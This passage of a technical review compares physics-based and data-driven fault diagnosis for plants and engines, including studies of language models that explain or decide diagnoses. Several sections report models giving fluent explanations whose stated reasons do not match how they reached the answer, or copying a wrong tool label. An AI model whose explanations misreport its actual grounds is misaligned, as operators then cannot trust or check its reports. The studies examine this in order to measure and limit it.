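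In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) distinguish rankings that leave the true cause off the list of candidates from rankings that include it but place it too low. For 98 faults from the two water testbeds and a set of building heating and ventilation data, a list of the 15 readings that had risen most above normal omitted the true cause in 53 cases. In 43 of those, the reading at the cause had not risen. It had switched state, fallen or stayed the same, for instance because a controller had offset a sensor's bias or because an actuator was stuck in one position.

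None of the conventional methods that Muhammad and colleagues tested ranked the true cause first in more than 21 percent of cases on any of the three datasets. Estimating a cause-and-effect graph from the records did not help. With graphs learned from several days of normal operation at the water-treatment plant, the true cause was in the graph 86 percent of the time but ranked first at most 8 percent of the time. The same ranking methods work far better for faults in computer services, where an overloaded service's own readings jump. There, a list of 15 candidates contains the cause 98 to 100 percent of the time. Good results on computer systems are therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a plant full of control loops.

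These results are evidence against using an attribution as a diagnosis, but they do not show that physical models do better, because neither study scored a physics-based tool. Fung and colleagues assumed that operators lacked the detailed system knowledge such a tool requires, and accepted that operators who had one would need attributions less. In the water testbeds, the true cause was a manipulated sensor or actuator, which was on the list of variables in all but two of the 50 attacks that Muhammad and colleagues used. But a leak or a fouled heater has no variable of its own, so a ranking can at best point to instruments near it. This is the strongest support for the claim that attributions alone cannot explain equipment faults.

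### A list of readings or a causal story

Defenders of data-driven detectors can reply that a less specific explanation may also mislead less. A ranked list shows only which readings looked unusual, so the operator knows the fault still has to be diagnosed. A report of a blocked connecting pipe gives a mechanism and suggests an action. If the report is wrong, as in the fuel tank example, the error is harder to notice because the explanation is coherent.

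The reply is sound, but it applies more to single confident answers than to physical models. At the reactor, the physics-based method reported two explanations for the startup event and three candidates for the faulty outlet thermometer, which made its uncertainty plain. By contrast, one data-driven tool for district-heating substations presents its three highest-ranked readings as candidate root causes, although the ranking contains no information about causes. Muhammad and colleagues, whose methods use no physical equations, warn that people may trust an automated ranking too readily. They recommend giving a person a short list of candidates, with the evidence for each, and letting that person decide.

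A causal explanation also makes predictions that an operator can check. If deposits have built up in both heaters, the gap between steam and feedwater temperatures should widen, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it had. A ranking that gives an outlet thermometer a high score gives the operator nothing similar to check. However, the operator needs time and another instrument to check a prediction. None of these studies measured which kind of output misleads operators more often.

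### Scoring explanations against confirmed causes

Settling the dispute requires testing physical models and data-driven detectors on the same faults, with the cause of each fault established independently. Such data are scarce. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) instead uses software to generate artificial records resembling batch production, so the true causes are known. Researchers can add a control loop or a delayed effect one at a time and see which makes a method fail. All eight methods tested got worse as the difficulties combined. But a simulator includes only the causes its designers put in, so it can't show what happens when a plant develops a fault that nobody listed.

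*MATERO-RCA* (2026) uses causRCA, a real industrial dataset in which each event is annotated with its root causes, and scores methods in several ways. The most lenient score requires only that a method's first answer be one of the true causes, while the strictest requires the reported set to match the true set exactly. If both feedwater heaters were fouled, a method that named only one of them would pass the first test and fail the second.

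A fair comparison would also have to include equipment faults as well as falsified readings, since falsified readings favour attribution. Some of the faults would need to be missing from the physical model, since a complete list of faults favours the equations. The scoring would need to give credit for a short list that contains the true cause, and for reporting that the sensor data are not enough to identify the cause, but penalise a confident wrong answer heavily. The reactor's startup event would make a good test case once someone had inspected the heaters or checked the flow meter against a second instrument.

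## Can a language model supply the explanation?

An operator has to turn a residual signature (a row of ones and zeros) or a ranked list of sensors (a bar chart) into a statement about pipes and meters. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can write that statement for either kind of software and answer questions about it. If it did this reliably, operators would read much the same prose whichever method raised the alarm, and physical models would lose some of the advantage their advocates claim.

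The answer depends largely on where the reasons come from. In some systems, diagnostic software identifies the fault and the reasons for its diagnosis, and the language model only puts them into words. In others, the software passes on a list of symptoms and the model has to find the cause.

### The chat layer on PRO-AID

In early 2024, Dave and colleagues connected PRO-AID to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. GPT-4 could take in only about 12 pages of text at a time, so the researchers wrote a program, the symbolic engine, to choose what to send it. The main part of the engine is a dependency graph that links each residual to the sensors, components and faults behind it. The engine also keeps recent sensor readings, calculates statistics from them, and collects the current residuals and diagnosis from PRO-AID.

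Operators can use three functions, which report the diagnosis, take any question in plain words, and analyse recent data from a chosen sensor. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes a press release's claim that the engine constrains what the model can write and so "acts to eliminate hallucinations", which are fluent statements with no basis in fact.

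Dave and colleagues print four of the model's answers, all from the test with the biased thermocouple TC 117. The first names the fault correctly, lists the five non-zero residuals with the sensors behind each, and ends with five sensors for the operator to check. It doesn't mention that the sixth residual, r4, stayed at zero, which decided the diagnosis. TC 117 and a flow meter, FT 103, both appear in all five listed residuals, so an operator can't tell from the list which one is faulty. A faulty flow meter would presumably have made r4 non-zero too, since every other residual uses that meter.

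The researchers then asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults. GPT-4 replied that those faults did not match the signature and would have triggered a different set of residuals. It listed seven of them, F1 to F4 and F7 to F9, but omitted F5. It did not explain which residual ruled out which fault. A useful reply would have explained, for example, that a bias in TC 114 would have left r3 at zero, but r3 was not zero. The dependency graph and the list of active residuals contained all the information needed for that explanation.

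The other two answers analyse individual sensors. For TC 117, GPT-4 correctly pointed to a sudden rise in the average and spread of the readings. For TC 119, a healthy thermocouple, it described a steadily rising average and a growing spread, and wrote that the readings were "becoming less consistent over time", but then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. Dave and colleagues count this answer as correct. The conclusion is correct, but the stated reasons suggest a fault. PRO-AID had already identified TC 117 as the faulty sensor, so GPT-4 may have based its conclusion on that diagnosis rather than on the statistics it described.

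This early demonstration covered one fault, had no scoring, and used GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. A newer model might well give the reply about r3. But the answers also show a limit of the engine, which supplied GPT-4 with true facts about the plant but did not test whether the model's conclusions followed from them.

### Newer systems that keep the decision outside the model

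Argonne National Laboratory now says PRO-AID calibrates its own parameters during operation and uses language models to explain its diagnoses to operators. *Developing a Natural Language Assistant for Operations and Maintenance in Nuclear Systems* (Clifford, Kultgen and Heifetz, 2025) describes Argonne researchers' work on a wider assistant.

Some nuclear projects give the model a larger role. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connects GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to an experimental rig and a simulation that runs alongside the rig. In one sample question, the operator asks the model to analyse the temperatures and "advise if it is safe to increase reactor power". A fluent but wrong answer to this safety question could do far more harm than a clumsy explanation of a residual.

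Other recent designs use the language model only to word the explanation. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), conventional detectors decide whether an odd reading reflects a change in the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data. A language model running on a local machine puts that decision into words, and a program then checks the text against six rules. For instance, the text must name the cause that the detectors chose, every number in it must occur in the evidence, and the check it recommends must belong to that cause. If the text fails, the operator sees a fixed template instead. When the researcher's model server broke down, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds.

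The author rated 50 explanations that had passed the rules and judged 46 of them faithful to the evidence. One small model with seven billion parameters wrote the other four, which gave the right cause and only real numbers but still misdescribed the evidence. The TC 119 answer would probably have passed the same three checks, since no number or cause in it was wrong.

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) applies the same division of labour to rotating machines. The language model receives a record of the fault class, the confidence, the vibration frequency that such a fault should produce, and how closely the measured frequency matches it. An engineer must be able to trace every claim in the report to a field in that record. This suits a physical diagnosis well because the expected frequency already provides a reason for the diagnosis.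 A record from a purely data-driven detector would contain only a score and a ranking, so the model would have no causal explanation to put into words.

### FaultExplainer and the Tennessee Eastman faults

FaultExplainer, by Khan and colleagues, relies on a language model for the causal reasoning. It monitors the Tennessee Eastman process with principal component analysis and raises an alarm when T² exceeds its limit for six samples in a row. The software then picks the six variables that contributed most to T² and gives the language model their percentage changes from normal, along with a written description of the plant. The model returns three possible causes and explains how each would have produced the changes.

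FaultExplainer relies on T² to detect a fault before the language model explains it. It detected 11 of the 15 known faults, so it could not explain the other four. In the split-pipe example, both the bad meter and the blockage left T² far below its limit, so a tool built this way would have missed them.

Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. When the models chose three causes per fault from a list of the 15, GPT-4o included the right one for 7 of the 11 detected faults and o1-preview for 9. Faults that the six variables could not tell apart counted as the same. The first cause was right for 4 faults with GPT-4o and 5 with o1-preview. Without the list, each model proposed the right cause or a related one for 8 of the 11.

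Language models explain some faults well. In one fault, the pipe that supplies reactant C lost pressure. The valve on that stream had opened by 13 percent while the flow had fallen by 9 percent, and pressures had dropped in the reactor, the separator and the stripper. Model o1-preview explained that the controller had opened the valve to restore the flow, that low supply pressure had kept the flow down anyway, and that the shortage had lowered the pressures downstream. A contribution plot would have shown the same variables but not how the changes were connected.

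The wrong explanations read as smoothly as the correct ones. In one case, the fault was a random variation in the temperature of the C feed, and the six variables given to the models included a 44 percent rise in the flow of reactant A and a 10 percent rise in the stripper's steam. GPT-4o diagnosed a loss of the A feed, although the A feed had gone up. The o1-preview model attributed the changes to a slow drift in the reaction kinetics, with weaker reactions making the controllers add more A and use more steam to strip out unreacted material. This diagnosis was also wrong, although it explained all six changes. Khan and colleagues blame the selection of variables as well as the models, since none of the six was directly related to the true cause. An engineer given only those six variables might have done no better.

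When the kinetics really did drift, and the models had no list to choose from, o1-preview blamed a drop in the flow of reactant D. Again the explanation covered all six changes. But the plant has a meter on the D feed, and a drop large enough to start the trouble should have been among the biggest changes. The D flow was not among the six variables the model received, and it received nothing else. PRO-AID isolated TC 117 because r4 had stayed at zero, but a model given only the variables that moved doesn't have this kind of evidence. Its explanation may therefore fit every change it was given and still be contradicted by a reading that did not change.

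### Language models that weigh the symptoms themselves

More recent systems let the language model seek more information. *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2025) describes one such system for a test facility at Cranfield University that moves water, oil and air through pipes. The software compares each reading with a prediction based on 500 samples of normal operation, and a language model describes the largest differences in words. The model then compares those descriptions with written accounts of the known faults, and it can request data from other sensors before it answers. The system needs no recordings of faults, but somebody has to write a description of each one.

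Li and Zhao tested seven models on 13 cases, taking a majority vote over five runs per case. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, named the right fault in 10 cases, and the weakest did so in 3. For a blocked water line, they also print the reasons three of the models gave. The smallest general-purpose model diagnosed a blocked air line and cited the air delivery pressure as evidence, but that pressure was falling, and a blocked air line would have raised it.

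DeepSeek-R1 considered the possible faults one by one. The air flow was above normal, so the air line was not blocked. The outflow had risen, which did not fit a blocked separator. There were no oscillations, which ruled out slugging, where gas and liquid arrive in surges. The water flow had dropped to zero while its valve was opening, so the water line was blocked. For the remaining fault, the model wrote that it would need a pressure reading it had not analysed, although it could have requested that sensor's data.

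This answer is closer to what an operator needs than PRO-AID's reply about the signature, because it gives a reading the operator can look up for each rejected fault. It was produced without a physical model's equations, which counts against the claim that only a physical model can support such an answer. But it is a single printed answer, and the rules it relied on, such as what a blocked air line does to the flow, came from the written fault descriptions and the language model's general knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 also got both slugging cases wrong, and Li and Zhao do not print its answers for them.

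*A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (Liang and Sin, 2026) gives the language model less freedom. The model calls a neural-network classifier trained on the Tennessee Eastman faults and reports the most probable fault if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 95 percent. Otherwise it calls a group of such classifiers and reports the alternatives with their probabilities. No language model Liang and Sin tested scored above about 0.83 for accuracy, even with half a point for naming the true fault as an alternative, and they attribute that limit to the classifiers.

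Their sample report gives fault 15 as the most likely at around 30 percent, with fault 21 at 29 percent and fault 9 at 12 percent, and tells the operator to check for symptoms of each. The true fault was one of the alternatives. The report states its uncertainty honestly, but it doesn't say what the faults or their symptoms are, or give a reason for suspecting any of them. A second language model, acting as judge, still gave it 5 out of 5 for quality, on criteria such as clarity, actionability and a proper statement of the uncertainty.

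The diagnosis agent in *OperAItor* has a more demanding task. For each suspected fault in a fixed catalogue, the model must list the evidence for and against it and the checks an operator could make to decide. As one safeguard, the software carries out an action only if the model cites measurements from a log it cannot write to. The model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence.

The same study gives some reason to doubt language models as judges. Its smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, let the simulated plant stop in 13 of 20 fault scenarios without any review of its actions, and in 15 when a second call to the same model reviewed them. Rule-based checks cut the number to 7. These figures are for actions rather than explanations, and a stronger judge might do better. Still, they make a perfect score from an automated judge weaker evidence that an explanation is sound.

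### When the model can overrule the tool

If the language model sees both the readings and a specialist tool's diagnosis, it has to decide between them. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) measured how well seven current models do this, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The main test used 150 Tennessee Eastman runs, 25 for normal operation and 25 for each of five faults. Each model received a summary of how the plant's 52 variables compared with normal, plus a definition of each fault, and chose one of the six classes.

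Each model answered every case three times. The second prompt repeated the first, to show how often an answer changes by chance. The third added one line with the diagnosis of a specialist model, a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) fitted to 300 labelled runs.

On average, the language models were right in 64.67 percent of cases on their own and 77.43 percent with the specialist's label. The specialist alone was right in 83.33 percent, so a plant that already had the specialist would have lost nearly six percentage points of accuracy by adding a language model. Always picking whichever of the two was right would have raised accuracy to 92.76 percent, because the models were right in some cases where the specialist was wrong.

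Across all 1,050 pairs of model and run, only the specialist was right in 295 and only the language model in 99. The models failed to correct themselves in 140 of the 295 cases and gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 99. Individual models erred in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the specialist's accuracy without help, but made none of the 15 corrections available to it. Claude Sonnet 5 made 56 of 58, but abandoned 9 of the 12 correct answers it gave when the specialist was wrong.

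Kim also tried changing the prompt. One version told the models to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better and not to defer automatically to either. Another added a reminder of their own earlier answer.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Corrections missed (of 295) | Correct answers lost (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's label | 77.4% | 140 | 15 |
| Label and an instruction to weigh both | 76.1% | 161 | 6 |
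| Label, instruction and its own earlier answer | 72.2% | 215 | 0 |

Both changes made the models less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong. In four of the models, more reasoning before each answer raised unaided accuracy by 5.2 points but raised accuracy with the label by only 2.2 points, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Parts of the set-up may have made the combination look worse than it would in a plant. The prompt introduced the specialist's label as "not itself physical evidence", which may have led the models to discount it. Kim also chose a specialist that made enough mistakes to study, and it labelled 14 of the 25 normal runs as faults. The language models made this mistake in 4.6 percent of normal cases on their own and 9.7 percent with the label. An operator might reasonably prefer the less accurate combination, because operators would soon ignore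 a tool that calls more than half of normal runs faulty.

Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, reports the opposite result. A language model that could overrule a naive Bayes classifier, another simple statistical method, raised accuracy by more than 28 points on simulated machine faults. The two findings are compatible because a capable model can improve results by overruling a weak tool but worsen them by overruling a strong one.

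In another of Kim's tests, on vibration recordings from damaged bearings, physical evidence made the models harder to mislead. The prompt included an engineer's suspicion of the wrong fault. When the models had only a general summary of the vibration, they abandoned a correct diagnosis in 34 percent of cases, after allowing for chance. When the summary also gave the frequencies at which each type of damage should appear, and the signal strength at those frequencies, they did so in 10 percent. On another bearing dataset, however, a similar change raised the share of healthy bearings that the models called faulty from 26 to 88 percent. Sorting the Tennessee Eastman readings by plant section, which added no physics, did not help.

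### Labels and reasons

Kim's study measured only labels. The prompts required the name of a class in a fixed format and prohibited any prose, so there were no explanations to judge. The results provide no evidence about systems such as PRO-AID's chat layer, where the model can't change the diagnosis.

They do bear on any system in which the model decides. In such a system, the explanation will support the model's diagnosis, which in this test was wrong more often than the specialist's. In 15 cases, a model gave the correct answer from the readings alone but a wrong one when it also had the specialist's label. In 14 of those cases, it copied the label, which was wrong. If the prompt had asked for reasons, an accurate explanation would have had to include the label's effect on the answer. An explanation that cited only temperatures and flows would misreport how the model reached its diagnosis,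 even if every reading in it were correct.

So a language model can make the two families look alike to an operator even though their explanations have different grounds. In PRO-AID, a program outside the language model computes which residuals moved and which faults each one implicates, and an engineer can check an answer against that record line by line. In FaultExplainer, the program computes an alarm and six contributions. The language model supplies the causal explanation, which an engineer can check only against the plant itself.

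### Testing the reasons against the computation

Few studies score the explanations themselves. In one, a single author rated 50 explanations. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) assesses explanations for correctness and engineering usefulness, separately from the accuracy of the predicted fault. Neither study tests whether the explanation would change if the computation behind it did.

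For a physical model, such a test would take little work. PRO-AID has nine faults in the purification loop, F1 to F9. Asking why each fault, when it is the true one, was not any of the other eight gives 72 questions. A program could mark the answers, because the dependency graph shows which residual should have moved and did not, or the reverse. Researchers could also alter the record, for example by setting r4 to non-zero, and ask again. The residuals would then no longer support a fault in TC 117, so an explanation that still gave that diagnosis would not be based on them.

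When a language model makes the diagnosis, its computation is spread through the network, and nobody can read the correct reasons from it. Researchers can still test its explanations by changing the inputs. They could give FaultExplainer's model six variables drawn at random and count how often it still explains all six. If it usually does, a complete explanation is not evidence of a correct one. They could also repeat Kim's paired prompts with written reasons allowed, and count how often the model mentions the specialist's label when its answer changed with that label. A detector's explanation would be more trustworthy if its stated reasons changed with the evidence but not with irrelevant readings.

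## Which approach finds faults more accurately?

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help operators if the software has missed the fault or named the wrong one. Advocates of physical models and of data-driven detectors each claim that their approach is more accurate, but they often use different measures. Four such measures are the detection rate and the false alarm rate, both counted by sample; the delay between the start of a fault and the alarm; and correct isolation, the share of detected faults for which the software ranks the true fault first. Because these measures trade off against one another, a figure for any one of them means little without the others.

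### From samples to alarms

The Tennessee Eastman simulation records its readings every three minutes, or 480 times a day. Alarm limits are commonly set three standard deviations either side of a reading's average. If the noise is normally distributed, a healthy reading falls outside these limits in 0.27 percent of samples, which causes about 1.3 false alarms a day for each variable. If the noise in the process's 52 variables were independent, at least one would fall outside its limits in 13 percent of samples (1 − 0.9973⁵²), causing about 63 false alarms a day. Real readings are correlated, so the actual number would be lower, but still well above 1.3.

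A rate per sample also doesn't show whether false alarms are scattered or bunched together. At 20 samples a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent means 72 false samples an hour, which an operator might see as 72 separate alarms or a single one lasting 3.6 seconds. Designers often make the software wait for several abnormal samples before it raises an alarm. FaultExplainer waits for six in a row, which removes most isolated errors but delays every alarm by at least 15 minutes, a large part of the 36 minutes that operators had at Toledo.

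Faults are also rarer in plants than in test sets. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of faulty samples and raises false alarms on 1 percent of healthy ones. In a test set that is half faulty, 99 percent of its alarms are correct. In a plant that is faulty 0.1 percent of the time, 100,000 samples include 100 faulty ones and 99,900 healthy ones. The detector catches 99 of the faulty samples and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are correct.

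### Tennessee Eastman scores

Recent scores on the benchmark are high. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers on 400 days of simulated operation. Two methods built from decision trees identified the correct fault 91 and 93 percent of the time, and a neural network that processes each sequence of readings forwards and backwards did so 99 percent of the time.

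The same study tested five detectors that learned only from healthy data. The best on most faults was a set of linear regressions, each predicting one reading from all the others. It scored above 98 percent on six step-change faults but only 65 to 70 percent on five other faults. The standard test runs last 48 hours, with the fault starting after 8. If the scores are ordinary accuracy over such runs, a detector that always signaled a fault would score 83 percent, only slightly below the autoencoder's best scores of about 86 percent.

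The results also leave out faults 3, 9 and 15, which most researchers regard as undetectable. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) kept all 20 faults in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, where they tested a network that learns how strongly each pair of sensors is linked. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a faulty sample gets a higher anomaly score than a healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The network averaged 0.77 across all the faults and 0.82 without the three hard ones. It scored only 0.515 on a step change in the reactor's cooling-water temperature, a fault on which the linear regressions had scored 99.7 percent.

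So the benchmark still separates good detectors from poor ones, but published scores are hard to compare. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that studies differ in which faults they report, whether they score single samples or windows of samples, and which measure they use. Studies also divide the data differently. If a study splits individual samples at random, near-identical neighbours from one run end up in both the training and test sets.

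A good score may not carry over to a plant. The classifiers were trained and tested on the same 20 faults, but a plant's next fault may be new. They also learned from plentiful labelled records, which real pilot plants typically lack, according to Ammar Khodja and colleagues. Test sets with equal numbers of each class can also hide a high false alarm rate. The specialist classifier in Kim's study of language models had good overall accuracy but classified more than half of the healthy runs as faulty.

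Simulation can also make physical models look more accurate than they would be on real equipment. In *A Realistic Simulation Testbed of A Turbocharged Spark-Ignited Engine System* (2020), the residuals averaged zero when the engine was healthy because the simulated engine and the diagnostic model gave almost identical outputs, a closer match than a model achieves with any real engine.

### Six methods on one engine

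The most useful comparison comes from a contest described in *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025). Six teams had to diagnose a four-cylinder Volvo engine on a test bench at Linköping University in Sweden. Each recording follows a standard driving cycle of about half an hour, with ten signals sampled 20 times a second. The possible faults were a wrong reading from one of three sensors and a leak in the intake manifold, the chamber that feeds air to the cylinders.

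The teams received one healthy recording, seven faulty ones and 94 equations for the engine, but not the parameter values. The organisers then tested the entries on 17 new recordings, one healthy and 16 with fault sizes that were not in the training data. They kept the exact scoring measures secret so that nobody could tailor an entry to them. The table gives average results in percent. The last column is detection multiplied by isolation, a rough estimate of how often each entry named the right fault when there was one.

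| Entry | False alarms | Detection | Isolation | Right fault named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressions with inputs taken from the engine's equations | 0.0 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 71 |
| Neuro-fuzzy models (if-then rules tuned on data) | 0.1 | 97.2 | 68.0 | 66 |
| Small neural networks with classifiers | 7.8 | 87.3 | 50.1 | 44 |
| Matching of statistical distributions | 41.6 | 84.5 | 48.8 | 41 |
| Variational autoencoders | 63.8 | 78.6 | 42.3 | 33 |
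| Deep network for correlated signals | 69.5 | 87.4 | 37.2 | 33 |

The neuro-fuzzy entry, a learned method, found the most faults and raised almost no false alarms, partly because it required more than 70 percent of the samples in a stretch to be abnormal. This requirement delayed detection by 4 to 39 seconds on the training recordings. When the method could not isolate a fault, it usually reported an unknown fault instead of a wrong one.

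The regressions from a team at the University of Bergamo were best at isolating faults because they combined physical models with data-driven methods. One regression predicts the intercooler pressure from the throttle position and its square, a form suggested by the valve equations. The software repeatedly refits each regression and tracks its coefficients, much as it could track the resistance of a blocked pipe. One set of coefficients changes with either a faulty air-flow meter or a leak, while another changes with a leak but not with a faulty meter. A small table matches these patterns to the fault.

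No contest entry used a purely physical method. Anna Sztyber-Betley of Warsaw University of Technology, whose entry used the small neural networks, first tried to isolate faults with signatures derived from the engine's equations, but failed. One analysis predicted different sensitivities for residuals with the same inputs. In another, every partial model responded to every fault, which she attributes to feedback loops and the connections between parts of the engine. These problems are a weakness of the signature method, though the contest made it harder to apply by withholding the parameter values.

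The zero in the false-alarm column comes from only about an hour of healthy test data, because each faulty recording is healthy for just its first two minutes or so. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to three false alarms an hour.

The deep network's accuracy depended heavily on the test data. On a test set that its designers sampled from the supplied recordings, it gave false alarms on 8 to 16 percent of samples and isolated each fault correctly 80 to 99.6 percent of the time. On the organisers' new recordings, the false alarm rate was 69.5 percent and the correct isolation rate was 37.2 percent.

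Other comparisons are less conclusive. An earlier contest compared six designs on a simulated wind turbine, but Jung and colleagues warn that a simulator lets entrants generate extra training data or extract the underlying model, so neither approach faces its usual difficulty. *Assumption-based Design of Hybrid Diagnosis Systems*, by Jung and Krysander, describes work by García-Álvarez and colleagues (2023) that fed physical residuals into principal component analysis and then reasoned from the residuals behind each alarm. The combination outperformed either method alone and a neural network that used no physics.

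Jung and Krysander argue that whether a method uses physical models or data matters less than whether it can decouple faults, meaning produce a signal that responds to some faults but not others. The Bergamo entry fits this view because its coefficients came from data, yet each set of coefficients was insensitive to particular faults.

### Outside the training range

Advocates of physical models say that data-driven detectors fail when a plant runs in conditions that their training data did not cover. The strongest evidence comes from a second contest on the Linköping engine, in 2025. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe the winning entry in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*. An autoencoder detects abnormal readings, and the software declares a fault once 80 percent of the readings from the last seven seconds are abnormal.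 The alarm then stays on until the recording ends.

On the supplied driving cycle, the entry detected 87 percent of faulty samples with no false alarms. On a new cycle representing city driving, the false alarm rate rose to 52.6 percent overall and 91.3 percent in healthy running. Because the alarm never clears, one early mistake could account for most of the 91.3 percent. The detection rate rose to 100 percent, but this means little because the alarm was on most of the time.

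The part of the entry that isolates faults held up better. It uses four small networks whose inputs come from an analysis of the engine's equations. It gave the true fault an average probability of 66.2 percent on the new cycle, compared with 77.6 percent for the same kinds of fault on the old one. This suggests that physical structure helps a learned model transfer, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the two parts do different jobs and the isolating part had trained on every supplied faulty recording.

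The 2024 contest gives similar evidence. Jung and colleagues attributed many of the false alarms to changes in ambient pressure and temperature. Faults can also fall outside the range covered by the training data. For the intake-pressure sensor, the only faulty readings in the training data were too low. Sztyber-Betley's entry isolated new errors well when the readings were too low but badly when they were too high. *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* (2024), which concerns attacks on a modelled autoclave, also found changing surroundings a significant challenge, although simple detectors otherwise did very well.

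One remedy is to train a single model on every condition the plant has operated under, but the model then has to accept a wider range of readings as normal. Ammar Khodja and colleagues argue that this wider range hides moderate faults and delays the detection of slow ones. They propose a separate limit for each operating condition but have not yet tested this. A plant that changes its product clearly needs separate limits. In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the Tennessee Eastman process makes its two products in equal amounts and then at nine to one, which changes the normal flows, pressures and temperatures.

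Another remedy is to withhold the alarm in unfamiliar conditions, as Mohammadi and colleagues do. On their simulated tanks, doing this alone cut false alarms from 9.1 to 2.2 percent of samples but nearly doubled missed alarms.

Argonne National Laboratory writes that nuclear utilities' experience with data-driven monitoring has been "less than satisfactory", mainly because sensitive detectors raised too many false alarms. Argonne develops PRO-AID, a rival tool, and gives no alarm counts to support this statement. The complaint is plausible, though, because four of the six entries in the 2024 engine contest raised false alarms on more than 7 percent of healthy samples. The neuro-fuzzy entry shows that a learned detector can do far better, at least on a familiar driving cycle.

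### Modelling error and small faults

Advocates of data-driven detectors reply that physical models are never exact, so their alarm limits must be wide enough to cover the error, which makes them miss small faults. This happens in the split pipe if, for example, the calibrated coefficient for branch A is 5 percent too high, at 0.0105. In a healthy pipe the model then predicts a pressure drop of 37.8 kPa instead of 36, and the residual r2 is −1.8. A limit that allows for this error will miss a meter that reads 1 kg/s too high, because that fault would move r2 by only 1.21 with the correct coefficient. It will also miss any blockage that adds less than 5 percent to the branch's resistance.

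Collecting more samples doesn't correct a modelling error. The likelihood test in PRO-AID averages out noise, but a constant modelling error adds to the score with every sample and eventually sets off the alarm in a healthy pipe. Engineers can subtract a constant error, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they reset their residuals after the reactor's startup, but an error that varies with the load will return when the load changes.

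The mass balance, total − A − B, contains no fitted coefficient. A meter that reads 1 kg/s too high changes the result by exactly 1 kg/s, and only the accuracy of the meters limits which faults the balance can detect. The objection therefore applies much more to heat transfer, friction and valve behaviour than to conservation laws.

There is little evidence from real equipment. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020), which uses a simulated engine, sets the limits on its physical residuals to balance false alarms against missed ones. This confirms that physical models face a trade-off, but not that it is worse than the one learned detectors face. Learned detectors miss small faults too. The autoencoder that won the 2025 contest found a 6 mm leak early, with a detection rate of 95 percent, but found a 4 mm leak only in the last 14 percent of the faulty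 period, about 24 minutes after the leak began. Coursey and colleagues attribute part of that delay to the seven-second rule they had added to suppress false alarms. Neither engine contest included a fully calibrated physical model, so nobody knows whether one would have found the smaller leak sooner.

### Does an explainable method score lower?

The Bergamo entry isolated faults best in the engine contest, and an engineer can check its diagnosis against a four-row table. The autoencoders and the deep network isolated faults worst. These results are evidence against many engineers' assumption that a more accurate detector will be harder to explain. The Bergamo designers had only eight recordings, and the engine's equations supplied some of the information missing from the data. The autoencoder team itself recommended adding engineering knowledge.

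The ranking can change with more data. The neural network beat the simpler tree-based classifiers by at least six points on the 400 days of labelled Tennessee Eastman operation. In detection, where every method learned from healthy data alone, the linear regressions did best on 11 of the 17 faults, a neural network for sequences on five, and the two tied on one. An engineer can read a regression's weights directly, so using the more transparent method sacrificed little accuracy on that task.

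*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports no trade-off either. The most accurate detector it tested on the Tennessee Eastman process learned a graph of causes consistent with how the process works.

However, a model that engineers can inspect may still explain nothing. Ammar Khodja and colleagues checked the links their network had learned against 22 pairs of variables connected by a pipe, a controller or a physical law. At most two of the network's 30 strongest links were among those pairs. Ranking the links by simple correlation found six of the pairs.

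Whether explainable methods are less accurate seems to depend on the data. When labelled faults are scarce, as they are in most plants, physical structure can improve both accuracy and explanation. An opaque classifier can be more accurate when a simulator supplies unlimited labelled faults. These comparisons changed several things at once, so they support this pattern but don't prove it.

### A test that could settle it

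Some of the groundwork for comparing the two approaches exists. Pill, Jung and colleagues revived a diagnosis competition in 2025 with three benchmarks that share a code structure and use similar measures. The organisers of the engine benchmark plan to add new driving cycles and faults. Braun and colleagues want benchmarks that compare different ways of adding physics to learned models.

A decisive test would compare a calibrated physical model, built by people who know the plant, with the best learned detector and a combination of the two. It would need months of healthy records, because an hour of data is too short to show whether a method raises one false alarm an hour or one a week. Entrants would tune their methods on an early period, and the organisers would score them on a later one that included operating conditions, fault sizes and at least one kind of fault the entrants had not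 seen.

The scoring should also put the methods on equal terms. Organisers could set every entry to the same false alarm rate, say one a week, counting a continuous alarm once. They could then measure how many minutes each entry took to detect each fault and how often its shortlist contained the true cause. A plant manager could use these results, unlike an accuracy of 99 percent on balanced data.

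## What each approach costs to build and maintain

Accuracy tests leave out the cost of building a system and keeping it accurate as the equipment changes. People usually expect physical models to cost more to build and less to maintain than data-driven detectors. The few published figures roughly fit this pattern, but most come from organisations that develop or recommend physical models.

Suppose a power station wants to monitor its feedwater heaters and pumps, and could install either kind of system.

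### Building the physical model

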